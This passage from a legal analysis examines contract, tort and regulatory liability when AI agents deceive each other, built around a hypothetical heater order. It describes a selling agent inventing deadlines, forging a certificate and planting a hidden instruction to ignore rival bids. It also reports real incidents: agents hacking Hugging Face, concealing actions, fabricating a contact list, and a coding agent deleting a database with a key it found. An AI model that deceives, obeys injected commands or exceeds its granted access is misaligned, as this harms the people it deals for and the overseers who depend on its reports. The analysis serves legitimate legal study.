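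However, it would be of limited help to the heater buyer. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would suspect an error, but $90 is an ordinary price for a heater, so a reasonable trader could look over the whole order and see nothing wrong.

### When nobody wrote the reply

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for software that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

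A selling agent built on a language model composes its own replies. Suppose it invents the ten-minute deadline. The model developer trained the model to hold a conversation, the vendor added general instructions about selling, and the supplier told the agent to sell as many heaters as possible. All three influenced the message, but none of them chose it. A court that looks for a programmer who meant to exploit a mistaken buyer may find nobody, and the supplier would then benefit from the lie because it used software to talk to the buyer.

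Making the model deterministic would not solve this. The agent would always give the same reply to the same message, but the supplier still would not have known what that reply would be. By contrast, the majority could examine Boonen's reasons for the 10-bitcoin price because he had chosen the figure himself.

The retailer can still rely on parts of the judgment. If the supplier's sales manager reads the logs, notices the false deadlines and leaves the agent running, the supplier has the knowledge the majority's test requires. Refusing to read the logs is a poor defence, because the court treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. Published experiments also make it harder for the supplier to argue that nobody could have foreseen the lie. In the tool market that Tang and colleagues studied, selling agents exaggerated when their only stated goal was to be chosen more often.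 But a retailer that can prove only that the supplier should have known must also show unconscionable conduct, and the court left open how strictly to define that.

### Linking an agent's act to its owner

A court must decide whether the agent's messages count as the supplier's before it asks what the supplier knew. The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they reached. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. The federal E-Sign Act, which also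 applies in New York, recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

Section 10 of the Uniform Act covers errors, but it does little for a deceived agent. It lets an individual cancel after making an error with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error and the individual acts promptly and gives back what they received. The retailer's purchasing manager might use this rule after typing 1,000 heaters instead of 100, but a buying agent can't, because it is not an individual. If the two companies had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that company could avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract govern the dispute.

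The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting with AI in mind. The Model Law, adopted in July 2024, expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute those actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 7 therefore attributes the false deadline to the supplier and the acceptance to the retailer.

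Attribution does not settle liability, and UNCITRAL leaves the retailer free to pursue a claim against its own agent's vendor. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left that to judges, so the Model Law doesn't resolve the disagreement in Quoine.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, comes closest to protecting a manipulated buyer. It would stop the supplier from relying on the buying agent's acceptance if the retailer could not reasonably have expected that acceptance and the supplier knew or should have known that the retailer did not expect it. UNCITRAL intends this to cover outside interference with a system as well as unexpected behavior by the system itself. Like Mance's test, it depends on the particular transaction, not on what a programmer foresaw. It also has the same weakness in the heater case, because an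 order for 100 heaters at $90 is roughly what the retailer sent its agent to place. The retailer would have to argue that accepting without comparing bids was a different and unexpected act.

A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL counts 88 countries with legislation based on or influenced by its older model law on electronic commerce, so model laws can spread widely. But a new law on contracts made by software need not follow the 2024 model law. The Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), for example, recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems", a term from an earlier UN convention. Businesses could also agree on rules themselves, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.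 The European Law Institute had not approved the terms as of the May draft.

### Can anyone rely on a lie told to software?

A false statement of fact that leads someone into a contract is a misrepresentation, and the person misled can often cancel the contract. In England, Singapore and most of the United States, this can apply even if the speaker honestly believed the statement, although damages for fraud require more. This helps the retailer greatly, because it doesn't have to find a programmer who knew the statement was false. However, it must show that it relied on the statement, which may be difficult if only its software read the safety certificate.

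The supplier could argue that it deceived nobody because software has no beliefs. Criminal defendants once had a similar argument about lies told to machines. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 addressed it by providing that a false representation can count even when it is submitted to a system that responds without human involvement. That statute doesn't govern the retailer's civil claim, but the same answer makes sense there. If the supplier wants to treat the agent's acceptance as the retailer's own, it can't consistently treat the agent's reading of the certificate, which led to that acceptance, as nobody's. A company that buys through a human clerk can complain about lies told to the clerk, and it should be able to do the same when it buys through software.

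The Singapore Court of Appeal did not decide this point in *Quoine*, but it discussed two situations that bear on it. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a buyer wrongly assumed that the oats he was buying were old. The majority in *Quoine* quoted a judge from that case who thought such a buyer must usually keep the goods, even if the seller noticed the error and stayed silent, but not if the seller was guilty of "fraud or deceit". On that reasoning, a supplier that keeps quiet about a faulty thermostat may keep its sale, unless some other rule requires disclosure, but may lose it if it forges a certificate.

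The majority also considered the case of a buyer who accepts one company's offer because of a lie told by another. If the seller neither knew of the lie nor took part in it, the contract stands. So if a delivery company's agent falsely tells the retailer that heaters are about to run out, an innocent supplier can still hold the retailer to the order. The result should differ if the supplier's own agent tells the lie, since its messages count as the supplier's.

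A small Canadian case supports that last step. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. In 2024 a civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. But the chatbot made its false statement to a person, so the case doesn't address software that receives one.

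Reliance may be easier to prove when the buyer is software, because the retailer could rerun its agent without the lie, which is impossible with a human buyer. If the agent ordered these heaters in 90 of 100 runs with the false certificate and in only 15 of 100 without it, that would be good evidence that the certificate caused the order. To run this test, the retailer would need a full log and the original model, which the vendor may have replaced.

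The retailer is the party that can seek to cancel the sale over the lie, because the agent was buying for it. The agent's vendor is not a party to the sale. A customer who later buys a heater never received the supplier's message, and compensation for an injury depends mainly on liability and consumer law. But if the retailer copies the certificate into its own listing, it repeats the false statement to its customers. A supplier could seek to cancel on the same grounds if a buying agent invented a rival bid of $82 to force the price down.

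### The heater order under each rule

The table estimates how well the retailer's three main arguments would work against the supplier.

| What the supplier's agent did | Misrepresentation | Mistake | Lack of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a false safety certificate | Strong | Weak, because the mistake is usually about a fact and not a term | Weak, because the retailer allowed the purchase |
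| Invented a ten-minute deadline | Possible, if the deadline affected the decision | Weak, because both sides agreed on the goods and price | Weak, for the same reason as the certificate |
| Hid an instruction to ignore other bids | Uncertain, because a command is not a statement of fact | Weak, because both sides agreed on the goods and price | Possible, if the supplier knew of the instruction |

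Because the certificate was false, the retailer could seek to return the heaters and recover its $9,000. If it has already sold most of them, it may no longer be able to cancel the contract and would then have to claim damages. It would also have a claim for breach if the contract itself promised certified heaters.

The supplier could say that its agent told the truth about the deadline, because an offer with a time limit does end when the time runs out, even if the agent would have made the same offer again later. The retailer would answer that the message implied the price would then be gone. Logs showing that the supplier's agent routinely renewed the price would support the retailer's argument. The retailer can put its loss at $800 if a rival was selling the same heater for $82, but it may have lost nothing if $90 was the best price available.

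The hidden instruction contains no claim about the heaters, but the retailer might call it a false statement about who was speaking if the text posed as a message from the agent's owner. Otherwise, the retailer's better argument is that the agent lacked authority. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the principal's conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe is permitted. A supplier normally needn't worry about a retailer's private instructions to compare three bids. But a supplier that planted a command to ignore those bids can't reasonably believe that the agent was buying as the retailer wished. The retailer's signed mandate shows that the agent could spend the money, but doesn't settle whether it had authority to make this purchase.

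Courts generally let an employer cancel a contract when the seller bribed the employer's buyer. A hidden instruction has much the same effect without the bribe. But software isn't an agent in the legal sense, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy. It would have to extend the rule further if the supplier's agent devised the instruction and no person at the supplier knew.

### Can software design do better than agency law?

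Desai and Riedl accept such analogies but oppose applying agency law directly to software. They worry that treating programs like human agents could lead to legal personhood for software and let companies escape responsibility. They prefer to use agency law to identify problems and software engineering to prevent them.

One of Desai and Riedl's main solutions is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. A human buyer with a $10,000 limit can exceed it and be dismissed afterwards, but an agent can't exceed it if its only payment interface rejects larger amounts. They argue that constraints like this may be stronger than the law's control over human agents, and they are right about spending limits.

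The heater order passes that kind of check because the goods, supplier and price are all permitted. The interface checks only the action the agent requests, so it doesn't detect that manipulation influenced the agent's reason for requesting it.

Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in two duties that they find missing from computer science: loyalty to the user and avoidance of conflicts of interest. A more loyal agent might refuse the supplier's hidden command, but it could still accept a forged certificate. Their third proposal is that agents explain their actions, so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. If the agent had to name the certificate it relied on before ordering, the purchasing manager could call the laboratory to check it. An explanation is less useful after a hidden instruction, because the agent may conceal what it did, as some agents did in Gray Swan's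 competition.

The approach works better if the retailer turns its reasons for buying into conditions that ordinary software can check. For instance, its ordering interface could block an order until it had received three bids directly from suppliers and confirmed the certificate with the laboratory. It could also require an hour's wait after each quote. These checks would stop the forged certificate, make the false deadline useless and expose a skipped comparison, though the retailer would miss some genuine short-lived offers. They would not make the supplier's agent any more honest. The supplier controls that agent and profits from its sales, so it has little reason to stop the agent from lying unless it could lose the contract or more over a lie.

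## Who pays for the harm under liability and consumer law

Suppose the retailer sells one of the heaters to a customer, the thermostat fails, and the heater burns her. She had no part in the wholesale order and may never learn that software placed it. Whether the sale between the two companies stands makes little difference to her. She wants someone to pay her medical bills and lost wages, and her easiest claims don't involve AI.

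### Claims over the heater itself

In California and many other US states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries it causes. A customer burned by a heater has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone was careless. She can sue the manufacturer, the supplier or the retailer. The retailer is liable even if a forged safety certificate deceived its buying agent. Some states protect a seller that didn't know of the defect, though often only if the customer can recover from the manufacturer.

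A marketplace may be liable too. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold on its site, because Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. An operator that only hosted the wholesale negotiation over the heaters has done much less.

A retailer that pays the customer can then demand the money from the supplier. If the supplier pays, nobody needs to examine either agent. The manipulation matters most if the supplier has disappeared or can't pay, because the customer and the retailer will look for someone else to pay.

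### What she would have to prove against a software company

The vendors of the two agents sold software, and US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The customer would probably claim negligence as well. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a state bill on AI by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the elements of negligence as a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, and an injury legally caused by the breach. A company breaches its duty if its conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

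The customer's lack of a contract with either vendor doesn't bar a claim for physical injury. New York's highest court settled this for cars in 1916, when it let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. But US courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. The retailer would therefore struggle to recover its $9,000 by suing the company that built the supplier's agent for negligence.

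Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so a vendor need not have predicted this particular forgery. A company that sells a buying agent for dealing with strangers can foresee that some strangers will lie. It can also read the published tests, in which agents paid scam websites and obeyed hidden instructions.

Causation is harder to prove. With the false certificate, she would have to show that the retailer would not have stocked these heaters without it. With the invented deadline or the hidden instruction, she would also need evidence that the agent would otherwise have chosen a safer heater. Even then, a court might decide that a burn is too remote from a lie about a deadline, because the risk such a lie creates is overpaying.

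| Defendant | The customer's best claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | It sold her a defective heater | Some states protect sellers that didn't know of the defect |
| Supplier | It supplied the defective heater, and its agent sent a false certificate | It may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find |
| Vendor of the selling agent | It could have found in testing that the agent invents facts | The supplier may have written the lie itself |
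| Vendor of the buying agent | Its agent skipped a safety check or obeyed a stranger | A careful person might also have believed the certificate |
| Model developers | They knew of a weakness, such as giving urgency too much weight | Other companies decided how to use the model |
| Marketplace operator | It ignored a warning about the supplier | It may have had no warning |
| Payment network | Almost none | It had nothing to do with the heater's safety |

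### When both agents contributed

The supplier's agent lied, and the retailer's agent acted on the lie. If the customer sues the vendor of the retailer's agent, the vendor will reply that the lie caused the harm. A deliberate wrong by someone else can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the defendant's job was to guard against that wrong. For example, a security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability just by blaming the burglar. The same reasoning applies to a vendor that advertises its agent as safe for dealing with unknown sellers.

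If several defendants were at fault, a jury divides the blame. Suppose it awards the customer $60,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 for pain, and finds the supplier 70% at fault, the buying agent's vendor 20% and the retailer 10%. In a California negligence case, she can collect the whole $60,000 from any of them, but each owes only its own share of the $40,000. If the supplier has vanished, she can still collect the $60,000 from the vendor or the retailer, but for pain she gets only $8,000 from the vendor and $4,000 from the retailer, which leaves her $28,000 short of the full award.

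Strict liability would close that gap. California courts generally hold each seller of a defective product liable for the shares of the other sellers in the chain. The retailer would then also owe the supplier's $28,000, and the customer would receive the full $100,000. The retailer would have to pursue a supplier that nobody can find, so it has a strong reason to argue that its vendor deserved more than 20% of the blame.

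### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system autonomously caused the harm. The section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system. This covers the supplier, the retailer, the vendors and the model developers.

California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously does less than it may seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which that defence had succeeded. Air Canada lost when it made a similar argument, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The committee also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The enacted section expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other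 parties' fault, which business groups had worried the bill would prevent.

It is unclear how far the bill lets a defendant argue that harm was unforeseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the Assembly's judiciary committee had expected the bill to block the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably. Yet the final text lets a defendant present evidence about foreseeability. The supplier cannot argue that its agent acted on its own in forging the certificate. But it can apparently argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to forge one, and a good lawyer could recast much of the first argument this way.

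The exception for other parties' fault matters most when two agents interact. The vendor of the buying agent can't blame its own software's autonomy, but it can argue that the supplier that deployed the other agent was at fault. It probably has to assign each share of the blame to a human or a company rather than to the other agent, because the section refers to the fault of a "person or entity".

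The retailer can use AB 316 too when it sues the supplier, but the law doesn't remove the intent requirement from a deceit claim. California's deceit statute requires someone to deceive another willfully and with intent, so if the agent invented the deadline and no one at the supplier knew, the retailer would need a claim that doesn't require intent.

### Ferguson's view that an agent is a tool

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, Bolt (2026) says that Ferguson does not see agents as independent actors with wills of their own. Bolt quotes him promising to resist "anthropomorphizing" these tools and comparing an agent to a hammer, where the person wielding it should suffer the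 consequences.

Ferguson also claimed that companies have announced that agents escaped their control, but that audit trails later showed the agents had followed instructions. The best-known incident only partly fits this claim. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Similarly, if a supplier tells its agent to sell as many heaters as possible and the agent forges a certificate, the agent has chosen the means itself, which a hammer can't do.

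This doesn't undermine Ferguson's conclusion about who is responsible. A company that sets a goal and lets software choose the means has taken a risk with other people's money and safety. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that had explicit safety rules but found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database in about nine seconds. Brinsa argues that the agent broke its rules but used only access that people had left within its reach. A supplier that wrote "never lie" in its agent's instructions would face the same objection if it let the agent send unchecked safety claims to buyers.

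Ferguson's view of vendors is narrower than his hammer comparison suggests. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC has since set the order aside. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the agency had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive material, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know that customers would use the product to break the law.

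On that reasoning, a vendor isn't liable merely because a dishonest supplier could use its selling agent to lie. The case is different if the vendor's own tests showed that the agent makes up deadlines when told only to sell. The vendor would then have reason to know that the agent makes false claims, and the agent sends them directly to the buyer instead of drafting text for a person to publish. A vendor can also be liable for its own advertising. On the day he dissented over Rytr, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do, as Brinsa recounts.

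Ferguson's remarks are not law, but they indicate whom the FTC will investigate. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the agency has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, which reportedly covers agents operating outside their test environments. The FTC can't award damages to the harmed customer, and she can't sue under the statute it enforces.

Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws extend poorly to autonomous agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity, requires intentional access. Intent is hard to prove if the supplier's agent devised the hidden instruction and no person knew.

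### California v. OpenAI as a test for vendors

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page doesn't mention negligence. The case is therefore a less direct test of vendor negligence than a negligence claim would be. The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky.

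California's argument about foreseeability could still help someone who sues a vendor. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models could act deceptively and destructively to complete a task, yet tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts this reasoning, a vendor that knows its agent lies to finish a task will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen another lie.

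These are allegations. OpenAI told Boone that California had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. In a negligence case, the claim that every major lab has identified the challenge could make an individual company seem less careless, but it could also make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

The comparison with the heater case has limits. OpenAI built and ran the agents and, according to the complaint, deliberately removed protections for the tests, whereas the vendor of a selling agent hands its product to a supplier, which writes its own instructions. The OpenAI case also involved no deceived buyer's agent to share the blame.

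Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, tests vendor negligence more directly. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists negligence and product liability claims, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) adds strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help people injured through other AI software. However, Florida's case is about harm to people who talk to a chatbot, and the burned customer never used either agent.

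A third case shows that a software vendor, and not just the business using its product, can sometimes face claims. A US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the ruling and an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which notes that contracts between vendors and deployers don't bind consumers or regulators. The firm also expects disputes between agents from different vendors, but says those cases have not fully arrived.

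### The European Union's new product liability rules

EU countries must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products remain under the previous rules from 1985.

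The directive settles a question still open in the United States by treating software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. A person doesn't have to prove fault to claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm or damage to private property. The directive doesn't protect companies or cover purely financial losses, so the burned customer can claim under it but the retailer can't recover its $9,000.

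Her simplest claim is again against the heater's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer. A retailer that ordered directly from a non-EU supplier may itself be the importer, and would then be liable in the manufacturer's place. A retailer that bought from a European wholesaler is normally liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within one month of her request. An agent that finds a cheap non-EU supplier could therefore greatly increase its owner's liability without anyone at the company noticing.

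She could also argue that the buying agent was defective because it followed a seller's hidden instruction. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how other products that connect to it could foreseeably affect it. That criterion suits software that interacts with other companies' software. But she would have to prove that the agent's defect, and not only the heater's, caused her burn. It's also unclear what safety the public is entitled to expect from an agent that buys inventory.

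*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant's case is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If several companies are liable, each owes the claimant the full amount. A company can't reduce what it owes because someone else's conduct contributed to the harm, so the vendor of a defective buying agent couldn't deduct a share for the supplier's lie. The vendor would have to recover that share from the supplier.

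### Does the AI Act's ban protect a deceived agent's owner?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else.

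The last point helps the burned customer. If the purchasing manager read the false certificate and approved the order, the supplier's agent distorted one person's decision and another person suffered a serious burn, which is significant harm. The case is weaker if the only loss is a price $8 too high.

The difficulty arises if the buying agent placed the order without asking anyone. The agent isn't a person, so on a literal reading nobody's ability to decide was impaired. Supporters of a broader reading could answer that the retailer decides through its agent, so deceiving the agent distorts the retailer's decision. They could add that the law is meant to protect people from harmful manipulation, and that the customer was burned even though the lie deceived software rather than a person.

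It is probably safer to predict that courts will read Article 5 literally, because they are reluctant to stretch a prohibition that carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article's other terms also suggest human victims. It refers to techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, and a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age, disability and social or economic situation. A model's tendency to comply with urgent requests doesn't resemble any of these vulnerabilities. The word "purposefully" also fits poorly when an agent invented a deadline on its own.

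As a result, the more a company automates its purchasing, the less the ban protects people harmed by a bad purchase. The EU could close this gap by extending the ban to techniques that distort decisions an AI system makes on a person's behalf.

Article 5 also gives the customer no direct right to compensation, because public authorities enforce it. She might be able to base a claim for a breach on national law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a law meant to protect others can owe damages to the people it protects. Her claim would again raise the question of whether those people include the customer of a company whose agent was deceived.

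### The United Kingdom's guidance on agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. Its central rule is that a business is "responsible" if its agent does something illegal. This holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law it explains is (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover (Lewis Silkin, *Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026).

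The retailer is therefore responsible for what its own agent tells customers. If the retailer copied the false certificate into its online listing, it misled them, even though the supplier had misled it first. The customer who bought the heater also has a contract claim against the retailer, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires goods to be of satisfactory quality and match their description. Neither rule requires her to find out why the agent chose that heater.

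The guidance offers the retailer little protection as a buyer, because UK consumer law protects individuals who buy mainly for private purposes. Separate regulations from 2008 ban misleading advertising aimed at businesses and might cover a false certificate in a sales message.

A problem similar to the one under Article 5 arises when a consumer shops through an agent such as Muse. The main UK test for an unfair practice is how it is likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. If a shop's agent shows a false deadline only to the consumer's agent, the consumer may approve the purchase without ever seeing the deadline. The better view is that the lie still shaped the consumer's decision, but the guidance is about agents that businesses use and doesn't settle when a lie to a shopper's agent counts as a lie to the shopper.

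### Missing logs, unknown sellers and foreign courts

A good claim may fail for lack of evidence. If a heater bought in November burns someone the following winter, the vendors may already have deleted the agents' conversation and replaced the models. Visa's 120-day minimum for keeping order confirmations is too short for such a case. Ferguson has said that audit trails "tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need records of who authorised a task, what the agent was permitted to do and which limits applied. Those records would help against a company's own agent, but they would not show what instructions the supplier gave to its agent.

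US courts can order both sides to hand over documents, and can penalise a company that destroyed evidence when it knew a lawsuit was likely. But a retailer that doesn't know it was deceived has no reason to warn the supplier that it might sue, and routinely deleting records is usually lawful.

The customer may also not know whom to sue. California lets a plaintiff name unidentified defendants and add their real names later. The state did this in its own case against OpenAI, which lists "DOES 1-100" as defendants. This preserves the claim, but the customer still has to find out who ran an agent that used a false name. An agent card with a valid signature might lead only to a web domain that has since expired.

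A customer may be unable to recover damages from a foreign supplier even if she knows its address. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker who had lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine couldn't sue the machine's English manufacturer in New Jersey, because the company had not directed its business at that state. A supplier whose agent answers any buyer that finds it might make the same argument. If the customer wins, she may still have to ask a court in the supplier's country to enforce the judgment. Few people would do that for a $9,000 order, though some might for a serious injury.

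These obstacles affect the defendants unequally, and the supplier that told the lie may be the hardest to reach. The retailer is easy to find and usually local, and its own vendor has a contract with it and a reputation to protect.

### Who should pay

The simplest answer is that whoever deploys an agent should pay for the harm it causes, because the deployer chose to use software, set its limits and kept the savings. This is essentially the CMA's rule. It gives every injured person someone to sue, even if they don't understand how the agent works, and it gives companies a reason to demand safer agents from vendors.

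*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues for a stronger version of this answer using Promise Theory, which models cooperation between independent agents. Because the receiver of an offer always controls whether to accept it, responsibility tends to fall "downstream", on the agent that accepted the offer and ultimately on its owner. On this view, the retailer's agent in the heater order didn't have to accept the certificate, so responsibility would tend to fall on the retailer.

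The same argument would put the blame on the customer, who is further downstream than the retailer and accepted the heater from it. She could not see the forgery any more than the buying agent could, and the freedom to refuse an offer is worth little to someone who has false information about it. Burgess accepts that negligence in making or accepting an offer could shift the blame, but courts that consider negligence are no longer assigning blame by position in the chain.

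Others would put the loss on the manipulator's side. The supplier gained from the lie, and making it pay removes the gain. Making the deceived side pay instead would push buyers' agents to distrust honest suppliers too. In the scam-website tests, a warning that made agents safer also reduced their successful purchases from legitimate shops. The moral case for this position is the strongest, and it holds whether a person or the agent thought of the lie. But if the supplier can't be found, the customer isn't compensated and the supplier has little to fear from a judgment.

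The practical case for making vendors pay is that they can retrain an agent, which a supplier can't, and test a buying agent against thousands of hostile sellers, which a retailer can't. They can also spread the cost over all their customers. The strongest objection is that a vendor doesn't control what deployers do with its product. A supplier that deliberately forges a certificate would deceive buyers with or without AI. If vendors always paid, retailers would also have less reason to check safety papers before they stock a product.

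In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more flexible approach, which puts the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose one safety certificate in 100 is forged, and each forgery leads on average to injuries worth $10,000. The expected harm is then $100 per order. If a retailer can check the certificate by phoning the laboratory for $20, it should. But if fifty retailers are considering the same heater, the marketplace could make one call for all of them, at 40 cents each. Making the marketplace liable for failing to call would then prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

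Which vendor is best placed to prevent the harm depends on the tactic. The buying agent's vendor is probably best placed to stop hidden instructions, and the selling agent's vendor to stop invented deadlines. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows precisely what prevention would cost each vendor, and that companies can't plan or set prices if a court decides only after the harm who should have prevented it.

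Not lying is cheaper than any of these precautions, since it costs an honest supplier nothing. Calabresi's approach therefore puts the loss first on the manipulator, as ordinary morality does. The two differ only when the supplier can't pay. The most defensible arrangement is therefore for the retailer to pay the customer in full, because the customer can find the retailer, and for the supplier to reimburse the retailer. If the supplier has disappeared, the retailer should be able to recover part of the loss from a vendor or marketplace that could have stopped the lie at lower cost than the retailer.

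California's law already comes close to this for a customer who is burned. It does much less for a retailer that has lost only money, because the retailer can rarely use negligence law to recover that money from a company it had no contract with. If no customer is hurt, but the retailer has 100 heaters it can't sell and the supplier has vanished, it has to rely on the warranty from the vendor of its own agent and on the marketplace's terms. Either contract may exclude the claim.

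## Government frameworks in Australia, Singapore and the United States

A retailer may recover nothing after a bad order, so it needs protection before it places one. Government bodies in Australia, Singapore and the United States have begun work on safeguards for AI agents, including agents that deal with outsiders. None of this work is legally binding.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the fullest account. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The study describes a range of safeguards and lets companies decide which are worth the cost. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

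### Three tiers of shared rules

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in an exchange.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It deployed every agent itself | A company's IT help-desk agents |
| Federated governance | The participants together, or a company such as a marketplace operator | Everyone has accepted the same terms | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |
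| Open environment | Nobody, though some participants may adopt voluntary standards | Checks on the other side, if any are possible | A personal agent that deals with strangers on the web |

The heater order belongs in the federated tier because both companies accepted the marketplace's terms. If the buying agent had found the supplier through a web search instead, the order would belong in the open tier.

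A company can also move into a different tier without noticing. Suppose a retailer builds a customer service agent for people, and a customer sends a personal agent such as Muse to ask for a refund. The retailer's agent is then dealing with software that the retailer doesn't govern and may never have tested its own agent against. A separate channel for agents wouldn't solve this, because an agent could still use the one meant for people.

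### What a single owner can fix

The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, puts models from several AI companies into a shared workspace. In mid-2025 four of its agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 then asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each agent lost more than eight hours of work.

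The false belief spread much as a manipulative message would, although nobody was trying to manipulate these agents. The operator could see the shared files and could have labelled each one with its author and evidence, and it eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information. If the agents had belonged to four companies, each company would have seen only its own records, and none could have removed another company's agent.

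Agents with different owners also have different interests. The AI Village agents all lost time over the imaginary list, but a supplier's agent may profit from the retailer's mistake. The retailer can't undo an order on its own once the supplier has accepted it and shipped the goods.

### Deceptive bargaining

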